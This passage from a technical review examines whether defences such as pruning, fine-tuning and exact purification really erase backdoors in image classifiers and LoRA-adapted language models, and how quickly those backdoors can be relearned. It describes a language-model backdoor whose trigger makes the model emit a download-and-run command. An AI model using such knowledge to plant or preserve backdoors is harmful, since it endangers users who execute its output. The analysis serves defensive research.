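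The experiments do not establish whether the 63% to 87% success after BAN and NAD is higher than it would be on a clean network, or by how much. Abad and colleagues suggest that the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region would be a universal alternative trigger, meaning one perturbation that works on many images and models. Even that evidence would need a clean-model control, because the clean network in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues was already vulnerable to a universal perturbation.

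### Altered triggers on pruned networks

Very little of this evidence concerns pruning, where an input-based test would be most valuable. Min and colleagues included the pruning defence ANP, but their 66.13-point average combines it with four fine-tuning defences, and the doubts about the penalty apply to all five.

Dunnett and colleagues built a perturbation search into their pruning method. For each clean image, the method looks for a change that makes both the full network and a copy without the channels most important to the clean task misclassify the image in the same way. It then adjusts the pruning mask until the pruned network classifies the changed image correctly. The search cannot aim for the attacker's target class because the defender doesn't know it, but in most cases the share of changed images classified as that class was higher than chance.

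This is the opposite of what Abad and colleagues found in their search without a target class, plausibly because Dunnett and colleagues' search cannot use the most important clean-task channels, which pushes it towards whatever the backdoor uses. Their search also has a built-in baseline, the chance rate of 10% with ten classes and 0.5% with 200. Their perturbations are therefore better evidence of a connection to the backdoor than a high success rate in a search that aims at the target class. But they come from the network before pruning, so they are not evidence that anything survives pruning.

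Dunnett and colleagues also extended the attack by Zhu and colleagues to a pruning defence by testing it on the pruned networks. The ASR alone would not show whether the backdoor survived. It could be low even if the backdoor remains, because the pruning method chooses its mask to make the network resist perturbed images. It could also be high without a backdoor, since the same attack fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network 85% of the time. To interpret the ASR, one would have to prune a clean network with the same method, attack it in the same way, and compare how much the trigger adds to the perturbation in each network.

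## Trigger signals that remain in other channels

A researcher who has the original trigger can also examine the purified network without retuning it or altering the trigger, by running triggered images through it and recording how its channels respond. These recordings can show that some channels still respond to the trigger. It is harder to show that the response comes from the backdoor or affects the output.

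### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) alongside their perturbation attack. The BEC compares three networks: the backdoored network (A), the same network after a defence has purified it (D), and a clean network (C).

Computing TAC in the backdoored network identifies the backdoor-related channels in each layer. The feature maps of the channels with those numbers are then recorded in all three networks on a set of triggered images.

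To compare the recordings they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each position in each selected feature map, and let $Y$ hold another network's. One subtracts each column's average over the images and forms $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$, whose entries measure how similarly each pair of images activates the layer. In the linear version, which *Lie Detector* (2025) uses to detect backdoors by comparing models,

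$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high when images that activate the layer similarly in one network also do so in the other.

The last step rescales these similarities and averages them over the $N$ layers. With $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ for the CKA between the purified and backdoored networks at layer $l$, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ for the CKA between the clean and backdoored ones,

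$$\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

The backdoored network therefore scores 1 and the clean network scores 0.

Here is one layer with invented numbers. It has a single high-TAC channel that gives one value per image, and there are four triggered images:

| | Backdoored | Purified | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
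| Image 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Image 4 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| CKA with the backdoored network | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled score | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

After centring, the backdoored column is (−3, −1, 1, 3) and the purified one is (−1, −1, 1, 1). With a single value per image, CKA is the squared correlation between the columns, here 8² / (20 × 4) = 0.8. The rescaled score is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. If the network's only other layer scored 0.25, the BEC would be 0.5.

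The purified channel scores 0.75 even though its average response to triggered images has fallen from 9 to 2, close to the clean network's 1.

### Which defences scored high

Zhu and colleagues report that backdoor existence coefficients (BECs) stayed high in purified networks whose attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero. The BEC was notably high after FST and relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, but none of these four defences prunes channels.

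For each attack, they also computed the correlation between BEC and the success rate of their full-access perturbation attack, and they describe it as strong in most cases. Each correlation presumably uses six points, one per defence, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The highest and lowest success rates also differ by only about 10 points or less for six of the seven attacks, and by only 1.6 for Blended. For four attacks, NC seems to have returned the network unchanged, since ASR is identical before and after. An unchanged network has a BEC of 1 by definition, and in all four cases it also had the highest success rate or tied for it. For each of these attacks, that single point would raise the correlation even if the other five showed no pattern.

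Comparing FST with FT-SAM makes the link look weaker still. FST had a high BEC and FT-SAM a low one, yet the full-access attack succeeded about equally often on both (96% on average). The query-only attack succeeded much less often on FST.

### Similarity that has nothing to do with the backdoor

The more basic problem with BEC is that a purified network inherits its weights from the backdoored one. Unless fine-tuning changes them a lot, channel 40 still computes roughly what it did before, for ordinary frogs and ships as well as for checkerboards. In a separately trained clean network, channel 40 may detect something unrelated, because training assigns features to channel numbers more or less arbitrarily. CKA doesn't correct for this. As *Lie Detector* explains, CKA stays the same if one rotates the feature space. The order of the selected channels therefore doesn't matter, but CKA can't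 find a matching feature in an unselected channel.

The clean network would therefore tend to score low, and the purified one high, even without a backdoor. Suppose researchers trained a clean network, briefly fine-tuned a copy of it on clean images, and trained a second clean network from scratch. If the first network replaced the backdoored one in the formula, its fine-tuned copy would probably score close to 1, although none of the three ever had a backdoor.

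Another difficulty is that centring removes any trigger effect that is the same on every image. All the images in the comparison carry the trigger, so if the checkerboard adds 7 to a channel on each of them, centring subtracts the 7 again. In the worked example, adding 7 to every purified activation would bring the average back up to 9 but leave the score at 0.75. In the extreme case of the earlier toy network, the ten detectors output exactly 1 on every triggered image, so nothing remains after centring and CKA is undefined (zero divided by zero). A real channel's response to the trigger varies somewhat from image to image. BEC can reflect this variation but can't separate it from the variation that the frogs and ships themselves cause.

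CKA is also unaffected by overall scale. If fine-tuning shrank every selected channel's response to a tenth of its size, the layer would still score 1, even though responses that weak would probably no longer change any classification.

Several controls would help:

- One could compute the same score for the same channels on clean images. If it were just as high, the similarity would come from the inherited weights.
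- One could score an exactly purified network, which also inherits its weights. A low score would suggest that BEC tracks the backdoor. A high one would be ambiguous, because exact purification might leave trigger detectors in place and only disconnect them from the output.
- One could put the clean and triggered versions of each image into the same comparison, so that the response to the trigger becomes part of the variation that CKA measures.

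The paper's main text reports none of these, but it does show feature maps from the last four convolutional layers, with channels sorted by their TAC in the backdoored network. The purified and backdoored networks have similar patterns, strongest in the high-TAC channels, and Zhu and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the backdoor persists. The maps show the size of the responses, which CKA ignores, but inherited weights would make the two networks look alike in these maps too.

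Other researchers have since adopted the measure. The other Zhu and colleagues, who repeated the retuning test in 2026, used BEC to check whether their own defence achieves "complete unlearning", and passed it through a sigmoid:

$$\sigma(\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}}-\rho_c)\big)}$$

The sigmoid stretches differences near the cut-off $\rho_c$ and compresses those further away. For instance, with $k = 10$ and $\rho_c = 0.5, BECs of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.27 and 0.73. The order of the scores stays the same, so any inflation from inherited weights remains.

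A pruned network would have a high BEC because the layers before the first pruned layer behave exactly as they did in the backdoored network, so each scores 1. If a defender pruned only the last of ten layers, the BEC would be at least 0.9, provided the last layer's score was not negative. This would happen even if the pruned channels had been the whole backdoor, so a high BEC in a pruned network could not be used to distinguish the two readings.

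### How many high-TAC channels do pruning methods find?

Pruning can leave strong trigger signals because it selects the wrong channels. To check this, Lin and colleagues ranked neurons using Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP, RNP and their own method, neuron weight change (NWC), then counted how many of each method's top few per cent were also in the top few per cent by TAC. To compute NWC, they train the backdoored network to do badly on clean images and add up how far each neuron's weights move. NWC overlapped most with TAC at every proportion they tried.

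A random ranking also overlaps with TAC, since a random 60% of the neurons will include about 60% of the top TAC neurons. Lin and colleagues plot proportions up to 60% on an axis that ends near 70%, so at 60% even the best ranking can't be far above chance. The overlap at small proportions is more informative because pruning usually removes few channels.

Iwahana and colleagues made a similar comparison in the layer just before the classifier. Among the existing methods, they found RNP the most stable. It had high overlap with TAC at small proportions on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but low overlap on Tiny ImageNet. Their own ranking did well on all three datasets. To get it, they look for the shortest vector $s$ that, when added to the features of every clean image, makes the network classify all of them as class $k$:

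$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\|s\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(s+\hat x_i)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other class } j \text{ and image } i$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. They solve this for each class and take the class with an unusually short vector as the target. In the CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than average, and the next shortest was 0.44 standard deviations shorter. They use the target class's vector as an estimate of TAC and report that the two are strongly correlated.

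A good overlap with TAC does not guarantee a low ASR, however, as their pruning results show.

### Pruning the channels closest to TAC

As a side experiment, Iwahana and colleagues pruned channels according to this estimate, with the same 20% pruning ratio as in their Fine-Pruning runs. They then fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent after pruning and then after fine-tuning:

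| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.74 → 100 | 0.30 → 98.81 | 0.00 → 0.34 |
| Trojan | 69.89 → 97.86 | 45.74 → 99.20 | 0.06 → 0.16 |
| Blended | 43.56 → 41.59 | 56.08 → 81.07 | 32.61 → 0.11 |
| WaNet | 36.99 → 20.22 | 69.98 → 47.00 | 0.00 → 0.22 |
| Input-Aware | 0.32 → 1.54 | 31.11 → 11.85 | 0.00 → 0.03 |
| LIRA | 87.60 → 26.02 | 6.49 → 14.04 | 68.37 → 0.15 |

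(Trojan stamps a small picture on the image, and LIRA learns a trigger that is almost invisible.)

In 11 of the 18 cases, the network still assigned more than 30% of triggered images to the target class after pruning. If the estimate is as close to TAC as Iwahana and colleagues report, pruning had removed most of the channels that respond most strongly to the trigger, so the remaining channels in that layer must have carried enough of the trigger's signal to change the output. ASR is better evidence of this than BEC because it depends on what the network does with the signal.

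The experiment is not conclusive, because it relies on an imperfect estimate of TAC. Iwahana and colleagues' TAC is also signed. If they pruned the channels with the largest positive values, they would have kept any channel that the trigger suppresses, and suppressing the "frog" features makes the model more likely to predict "plane". Repeating the experiment with the true TAC, ranked by absolute value, would remove both doubts.

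The results suggest that, in the last layer before the classifier, many of these backdoors don't rely on only a few channels, though they could still do so in another layer. On the CIFAR-10 BadNets network, RNP, which can prune in any layer, reduced ASR to 6.90% and kept clean accuracy at 93.17%. Pruning by estimated TAC left ASR at 37.74% and clean accuracy at 88.87%.

The second number in each cell helps show whether a pruned backdoor can return through training on clean images alone, which the retuning experiments left open. The BadNets backdoor on traffic signs did return, with ASR rising from 0.30% to 98.81%. Clean accuracy rose only from 94.51% to 95.08%, so a general recovery of a damaged network can't explain the backdoor's return. Across the 18 cases, clean fine-tuning raised ASR by more than 5 points in six, lowered it by more than 5 in six, and changed it little in the other six.

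Lin and colleagues set the most-changed weights in the neurons with the highest NWC to zero, which brought ASR to 0% for four attacks on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data then raised ASR to 1.69% for BadNets and to between 5.57% and 7.60% for the other three. These increases are small, and clean accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points at the same time, so some of the rise in ASR may just be the network recovering.

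Neither experiment shows where the returning signal came from. Iwahana and colleagues do not state whether the pruned channels stayed at zero during fine-tuning. If they stayed at zero, the later weights must have learned to use trigger responses in the other channels. If not, the pruned channels may have become active again.

### How much TAC is left after pruning

Recomputing TAC in the pruned network would show how much of the trigger response remains in each layer, but Iwahana and colleagues did not do this. TAC must be unchanged in layers before the earliest pruned channel and zero in a pruned channel inside a residual block, but the amount left in the other channels after the earliest pruned one must be measured.

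Measuring the trigger response that remains after pruning also requires a clean network as a control, because a visible pattern such as a checkerboard will change activations in any network. Lin and colleagues recorded average activations in the last convolutional layer of a clean and a backdoored network, with and without a trigger. The highest value was 0.57 in the clean network and 1.71 in the backdoored one. A residual response is therefore interesting only if it exceeds that of a comparable clean network.

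A researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a pruned network's activations to distinguish triggered images from clean ones. The probe could succeed because the backdoor's detectors survived, but it could also succeed on a network that never had a backdoor, because ordinary edge and corner detectors respond to a checkerboard trigger.

### Signals that are present and signals that the output uses

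Even a large residual TAC need not affect the classification. In the last layer before the classifier, one can calculate the effect exactly. If $\Delta_k$ is the signed change that the trigger causes in channel $k$, it moves the score for "plane" relative to "frog" by

$$\sum_k\,(w_{\mathrm{plane},k}-w_{\mathrm{frog},k})\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a defence keeps three channels as they are and retrains only the final layer. In this invented example, the weights in the table are the differences in brackets:

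| Channel | Change from trigger | Old weight | Old effect | New weight | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +10 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | +4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | | | +14 | | 0 |

If "frog" leads by 10 points without the trigger, the old network classifies the triggered frog as a plane and the new one classifies it as a frog. The three channels respond to the trigger exactly as before, so their TAC is unchanged, a linear probe would work just as well, and this layer's BEC would be 1.

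FST may be a real case of this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its reinitialised final layer cuts the backdoor's activations off from the output, which would explain why FST combined a high BEC with a low ASR. Earlier layers have no such simple sum, because a channel's effect depends on everything the later layers do with it. A researcher has to change the channel's activation in those layers and see whether the output changes.

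A trigger signal that does not affect the output can begin to affect it if someone trains the network again. The BadNets backdoor in Min and colleagues' FST network returned fully in the retuning test, perhaps because the old checkerboard detector still worked and only its connection to the "plane" class was missing.

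## Why relearning is fast and what makes removal last

Reconnecting surviving detectors to "plane" may take very little training. The toy network with ten detectors and a gate lets us calculate how little.

### Counting the steps

Suppose a defender has deleted the gate. The ten detectors still output 1 when the checkerboard appears and 0 otherwise, and on a triggered frog the "frog" logit is 10 higher than the "plane" logit. We then add a direct weight from each detector to the "plane" logit, starting all ten at zero so that the network's outputs don't change yet. An attacker then trains the network on triggered frogs labelled "plane".

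For a detector with output $a_i$ and direct weight $w_i$, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=-(1-p)\,a_i$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to "plane". One training step at learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)a_i$ to each weight, which raises the "plane" logit by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,(1-p)\sum_i a_i^2$$

At the start $p$ is about 0.00005, so $1-p$ is almost exactly 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, each weight grows by 0.1 and the logit by 1. If the gradient kept its initial value, "plane" would catch up with "frog" after about 10 steps. (The gradient shrinks as $p$ rises, which makes it 11.)

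| Surviving detectors | Points added per step | Steps to close a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1 | 10 |
| Ten, at half strength | 0.25 | 40 |
| One | 0.1 | 100 |
| None | 0 | No direct route |

Halving the detectors' outputs makes relearning four times slower, because a detector's output scales both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight adds to the logit. With no detectors left, the direct weights receive no gradient, and training would first have to build a checkerboard filter.

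The clean images in a retuning set do little to slow relearning. A detector that outputs 0 on clean images has no effect on them, so they give its weight no gradient. A network that never had a backdoor also contains edge and corner detectors that respond to a checkerboard, but these respond to frogs and ships too. Raising their weights would raise the "plane" score of clean frogs, and the 995 clean images in the BadNets retuning set would push the weights back down. This difference could explain much of the relearning advantage.

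The step counts don't apply to a real network. Min and colleagues retuned at a tenth of the toy's learning rate, and only a few of their images contained the trigger.

If the defender had only set the gate's scale to zero and left it trainable, the gate would reopen even faster. The gate would add 12 points at a scale of 1, so the gradient for the scale is −12. A single step moves the scale to 1.2 and adds 14.4 points, which is enough to restore the backdoor.

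### Five poisoned examples for a language model

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, an unreviewed preprint, ran a relearning test in which pruned parts could not come back. They worked with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a language model. LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h(x)=Wx+\beta BAx$$

Here $A$ reduces the input $x$ to eight numbers, $B$ maps them to a change in the output, and $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. The eight numbers correspond to the detectors in the toy model, and $B$ contains the weights leading out of them.

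Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters and 168 adapted matrices. Fu and Gao trained an adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a code comment at the end of the instruction, and the target output was a command that downloads and runs a script from a remote server.

They then edited the adapter in several ways. For each matrix, their own basic method finds the direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output most and removes it from $B$. They also adapted Fine-Pruning and ANP to remove some of the eight channels. Fine-Pruning had to remove four of the eight in every matrix to bring ASR to 0%, and the ANP version, which ranked channels by their response to the trigger, had to remove two.

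For the relearning test, they merged the edited adapter into the model's weights, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows ASR on held-out prompts and the average loss on the five examples during the first epoch:

| Starting point | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from $B$ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
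| One direction removed from both $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 48.7% | 100% | 1.719 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained only on clean instructions | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

Most of the other edited adapters, including the pruned ones, reached between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch. If the loss is the usual average per token, 0.399 means the edited model typically assigned each token of the attacker's text a probability of 67%, compared with 10% for the base model. The edited model had stopped producing the command but was still much closer to producing it than the base model was.

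This result is more useful than the CIFAR-10 retuning test in one respect, because after merging, a pruned channel is gone from the product $BA$ and leaves no zeroed value that training could raise again. The head start must therefore have come from what the pruning left in the other channels. But the pruning was spread over 168 matrices and left at least half of the channels in each, so it resembles an incomplete removal more than a complete cut through a bottleneck.

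The advantage was also brief, as the base model went from 0% ASR after seeing each of the five examples once to 100% after seeing them twice. If Fu and Gao had measured only after the second epoch, the edited adapters would have looked no different from a model that never had a backdoor. The figures are also coarse, because most come from 12 prompts, so 91.7% means 11 out of 12.

### Does the surviving trigger response predict relearning?

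In the toy, the speed of relearning depends on how strongly the surviving detectors respond. Fu and Gao tested a similar idea by removing one more direction from both $A$ and $B$ in each of six rounds, then measuring how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained:

| Rounds | Trigger effect remaining | Size of the adapter's weight change | ASR after 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30% | 3.455 | 100% |
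| 2 | 36.56% | 2.931 | 100% |
| 3 | 28.43% | 2.514 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.72% | 2.137 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.85% | 1.766 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.36% | 1.379 | 0% |

The rank correlation between the remaining trigger effect and ASR is 0.986, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends only on the order of six points, all from one model. The size of the weight change also falls in every round, so it has the same correlation with ASR.

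In a separate control, Fu and Gao shuffled or rotated the poisoned adapter's $B$. This destroyed its alignment with the trigger but kept its weight change at 4.376, larger than in any row of the table. After one epoch, these adapters had 0% ASR, and their first-epoch losses were close to the base model's. These results suggest that relearning was fast because of what the remaining weights did, since a large leftover weight change was not enough.

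Fu and Gao also derived a counterpart to the toy's gradient. If $u$ is the output direction removed from $B$, the gradient that would restore it has length

$$\big\|u^\top\nabla_{B}\mathcal{L}\big\|=\beta\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)\,a^\top\big]\Big\|$$

where $a$ holds the eight numbers from $A$ on a triggered input, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the output. As in the toy, it is an error signal multiplied by a detector's response, and $A$ still responds because the edit changed only $B$. The gradient was nonzero in all 168 matrices. That alone means little, since almost any direction receives some gradient, but the removed direction received on average 3.47% of the total squared gradient, about 31 times as much as a random direction would.

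This calculation applies to an attacker who continues training the edited adapter. In the relearning test, Fu and Gao had already merged the adapter, so the old $A$ could no longer supply $a$. The gradient result supports the toy's mechanism but does not explain the ASRs in the first table.

### Mixing backdoored and purified weights

Min and colleagues looked for the cause of fast relearning in the position of the purified weights relative to the backdoored ones. They took the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, and of a purified one, $W_1$, and mixed them:

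$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The network is the backdoored one at $t = 0$ and the purified one at $t = 1$. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured at points in between, without any training.

As the weights were moved from the purified network back towards the backdoored one, the exactly purified network's ASR stayed at or below 2% until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network ($t < 0.2$). Networks from the other defences tended to regain more than 20% ASR once $t$ fell below 0.5. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary purification stops too early, as soon as ASR is low, and leaves the network close enough to the backdoored one for retuning to restore the backdoor. Exact purification moves the network further away. If the backdoor stopped working at the same distance from $W_0$ in both cases, exact purification would have moved the weights 2.5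 times as far, because it reached that distance at $t = 0.2$ instead of 0.5.

The toy network shows why the value of $t$ at which the backdoor returns needs caution, since it depends on how far the backdoor overshoots the margin as well as on what purification has left behind. Suppose a defender prunes the gate by cutting its outgoing weight from 6 to 0 and changes nothing else. In the mixture that weight is $6(1-t)$, so the gate adds $12(1-t)$ points to "plane", which exceeds the margin of 10 only when $t$ is below 0.17. By this measure the pruned network does as well as exact purification, yet all ten detectors survive and the network could relearn the backdoor in about 10 steps. If the original weight had been 12, the backdoor would return at $t = 0.58$ with the same detectors in place.

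Min and colleagues also describe the backdoored and purified networks as lying in separate basins, regions of weights with low error, because the error on triggered images rises sharply between them. That error has to rise somewhere, since it is low at one end and high at the other. The usual sign of separate basins is a hump in error that is higher than both ends, and they found almost no hump on clean images. The mixing experiment usefully describes how these defences differ, but retuning does not have to follow the straight line back to $W_0$, and a late return of the backdoor on that line is weak evidence that the detectors have gone.

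### Training where the backdoor still works

Fine-tuning on clean images often fails to remove a backdoor because the network already classifies those images well, so the gradients are small. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training images. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the sizes of the weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed.

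Their remedy is FT-SAM, one of the defences in the retuning test. It computes each gradient at a nearby set of weights, where the loss on clean images is higher, and applies that gradient to the current weights. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues developed after their mixing experiment, has the same form but steps towards the backdoored network instead. Both updates can be written as

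$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(W+s)$$

with

$$s_{\text{FT-SAM}}=\rho\,\frac{T^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(W)}{\|T\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(W)\|_2},\qquad s_{\text{PAM}}=\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute weights, which lets large weights move further, and $\rho$ sets the size of the step. FT-SAM uses clean images. PAM also uses images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, each with its correct label.

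The toy network shows why the step back could help. Once the gate's weight is zero, the network scores a triggered frog 10 points higher as "frog" than as "plane". The loss is almost zero and no gradient can pass through the gate to the detectors, so training stalls and leaves them intact. If the step back raises the gate's weight to 5.5, the gate adds 11 points to "plane", which then leads by 1. The loss rises to about 1.3, and its gradient reaches the detectors through the reopened gate. PAM can therefore keep changing the detectors after ASR has fallen to zero.

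Here are PAM's results, averaged over the attacks on each network. The last column gives the ASR of a network that never had a backdoor after the same retuning:

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, before → after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning | Never backdoored, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.57 → 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.73% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.14 → 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.79% |
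| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.60 → 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 3.12% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.83 → 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.10 → 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 1.36% |

The relearning advantage has nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of it remains on Tiny ImageNet, especially for SSBA, which returned to 14.26% compared with 2.72% in the clean network. PAM also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by almost five points. Min and colleagues write that the average after retuning is below 4.5% on all three datasets, which does not match their figure of 7.48%.

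They also set the step size $\rho$ separately for each attack on CIFAR-10, at 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender would not know which attack she faced. Small steps were less effective against Blended, where ASR after retuning was 33.29% with $\rho = 0.1$, 10.06% with 0.3 and 2.69% with 0.5. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 cut ASR to 0.30%, but clean accuracy was 91.99%, compared with 94.03% at 0.1. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. A defender could do this without knowing the trigger, but her level of protection would still depend on the attack.

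The direction of the step seems to matter more than smoothness. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that planting a backdoor leaves a network in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and that moving it to a smoother one removes the backdoor. Min and colleagues did not test that defence, but FT-SAM also seeks smoother minima, and its backdoors returned quickly. They also combined FT-SAM's kind of step with the reconstructed triggers that PAM uses. After retuning, ASR was between 92.01% and 100% for all four attacks. (The combination had not fully removed the Blended backdoor in the first place, leaving its ASR at 42.49%.)

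### Removing directions from a weight update

PAM works by further training, whereas OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' method for vision-language models, edits the weights once. The edit uses the difference between the backdoored adapter and the public pretrained adapter it came from, $\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{bd}} - W_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Some of this difference comes from learning to write captions and some from the backdoor. To separate them, the defender fine-tunes the pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The resulting adapter captions poorly, but its weights have already started to move in the directions typical of ordinary training.

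The defender then takes the ten main input directions of each weight change and compares the two sets using principal angles. The method pairs each direction in one set with the closest available direction in the other, so a small angle means that the two adapters share a direction and an angle near 90° means that only one of them has it. When Yang and colleagues compared backdoored adapters with ones trained only on clean data, most angles were below 30°, but at least one exceeded 70° for every attack. OrthoPurify flags every direction above 50°, collects the flagged directions in a matrix $D$, and removes them:

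$$W_{\mathrm{pur}}=W_{\mathrm{bd}}-\Delta W\,DD^\top$$

In LLaVA, removing three of the ten directions in the weight change reduced the BadNets backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. Those three accounted for 3.4% of the weight change's squared size. Removing three of the ten at random left an average ASR of 70.7%, although the results varied widely between draws. Removing the three that best matched clean training took out 15.4% of the squared size but left ASR at 83.79%.

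Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the flagged directions and discarding the rest of the weight change, and ASR was low. The flagged directions were necessary for the backdoor but could not produce it alone, as would be expected if they were a bottleneck in a larger computation. The result does not prove this, because the discarded part also contained ordinary captioning skill, and a model that writes poor captions may be less able to write the attacker's phrase.

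They then measured how much of the weight change along the flagged directions remained after other defences, and found that each defence left at least 93%. Fine-Pruning therefore stopped the BadNets backdoor but left nearly all of the weight change that OrthoPurify removes, which is consistent with the backdoor returning quickly when the researchers poisoned the model again.

OrthoPurify needs the weights from before the poisoning. A defender who receives a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned photographs has no pretrained version to compare it with, so the method does not transfer directly to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

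Fu and Gao's dual-subspace method removes more, taking six directions out of both $A$ and $B$ in one pass and leaving at most two of the adapter's eight dimensions. On the main model, ASR was 0% after one epoch of relearning and 100% after two, the same as for the base model. Removal alone can hardly do better, because removing everything from the adapter leaves just the base model. The method did worse on InternLM2.5-1.8B, which has a different architecture, where ASR was already 100% after one epoch.

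Filling the six empty dimensions with directions from an adapter trained on 1,000 clean instructions lowered ASR after two epochs to 25.0% on the 12 prompts. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, ASR was 43.3%, about the same as the 42.0% for the clean adapter. All of these models reached 100% after three epochs.

### Does resistance to relearning show erasure?

The clean adapter resisted poisoning better than the base model even though it had never contained a backdoor, so its resistance did not come from removing one. Fu and Gao traced the resistance to what the adapter had learned. When they rotated its output directions at random, keeping the size of the weight change and all its singular values, the attack success rate after two epochs went back up to 100%. Training on clean instructions had made the correct answers more likely, and the poisoned examples first had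 to overcome this.

Removal and resistance can therefore both lower the ASR after relearning. In Fu and Gao's experiment, the dual-subspace method alone comes closest to removal, because its result matches the base model. The extra protection from the clean directions is resistance. For exact purification, the retuning test did not establish whether removal or resistance was responsible.

In the toy model, resistance that leaves the detectors working takes much longer to build than to undo. Suppose the ten detectors and the gate stay as they were, so that "plane" leads by 2, and exact purification trains only the direct weights, pushing them below zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, purification takes about 155 steps to give "frog" a lead of 5 and about 22,000 to give it a lead of 10, because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. Retuning would undo those leads in 6 and 11 steps,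 respectively. If the detectors in the exactly purified networks were intact, one might therefore expect at least some of those backdoors to return quickly, but none did.

A weakness of this argument is that the same fading gradient would also stop exact purification from weakening the detectors much, so the toy model does not explain why the effect of purification lasts. In the real experiments, exact purification also used many more triggered images than retuning did, and retuning used so few poisoned images that even a modest lead could be enough for the removal to last.

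PAM and BTI-DBF train on the same kind of reconstructed triggers. Backdoors returned after BTI-DBF but mostly did not after PAM, so PAM's step back towards the backdoored weights must have helped. However, PAM's objective does not specify how the network should satisfy it. To classify a triggered frog correctly while the gate is partly open, the network can either weaken its detectors or increase the lead of "frog" over the other classes until the gate can no longer overcome it.

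After retuning, PAM's Blended network had a lower attack success rate than the clean network. That would be consistent with resistance, but the gap is again small enough to be noise.

How fast the "plane" logit rises would be more informative than the final ASR. Suppose one network has ten working detectors and a 60-point lead for "frog" over "plane", while another has one detector and a 10-point lead. After 50 retuning steps, the "plane" logit has risen by about 50 points in the first network and 5 in the second, but both still have an ASR of 0%. A researcher could track this logit on triggered images from the first retuning step in an exactly purified network, a PAM network and a clean one. If it rose much faster in a purified network than in the clean one while the ASR stayed low, the purified network's detectors probably survived and a larger lead was keeping the ASR low.

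## Experiments that separate a bottleneck from the whole computation

The argument for the bottleneck reading rests mostly on how quickly pruned networks relearn their backdoors. Its premises are:
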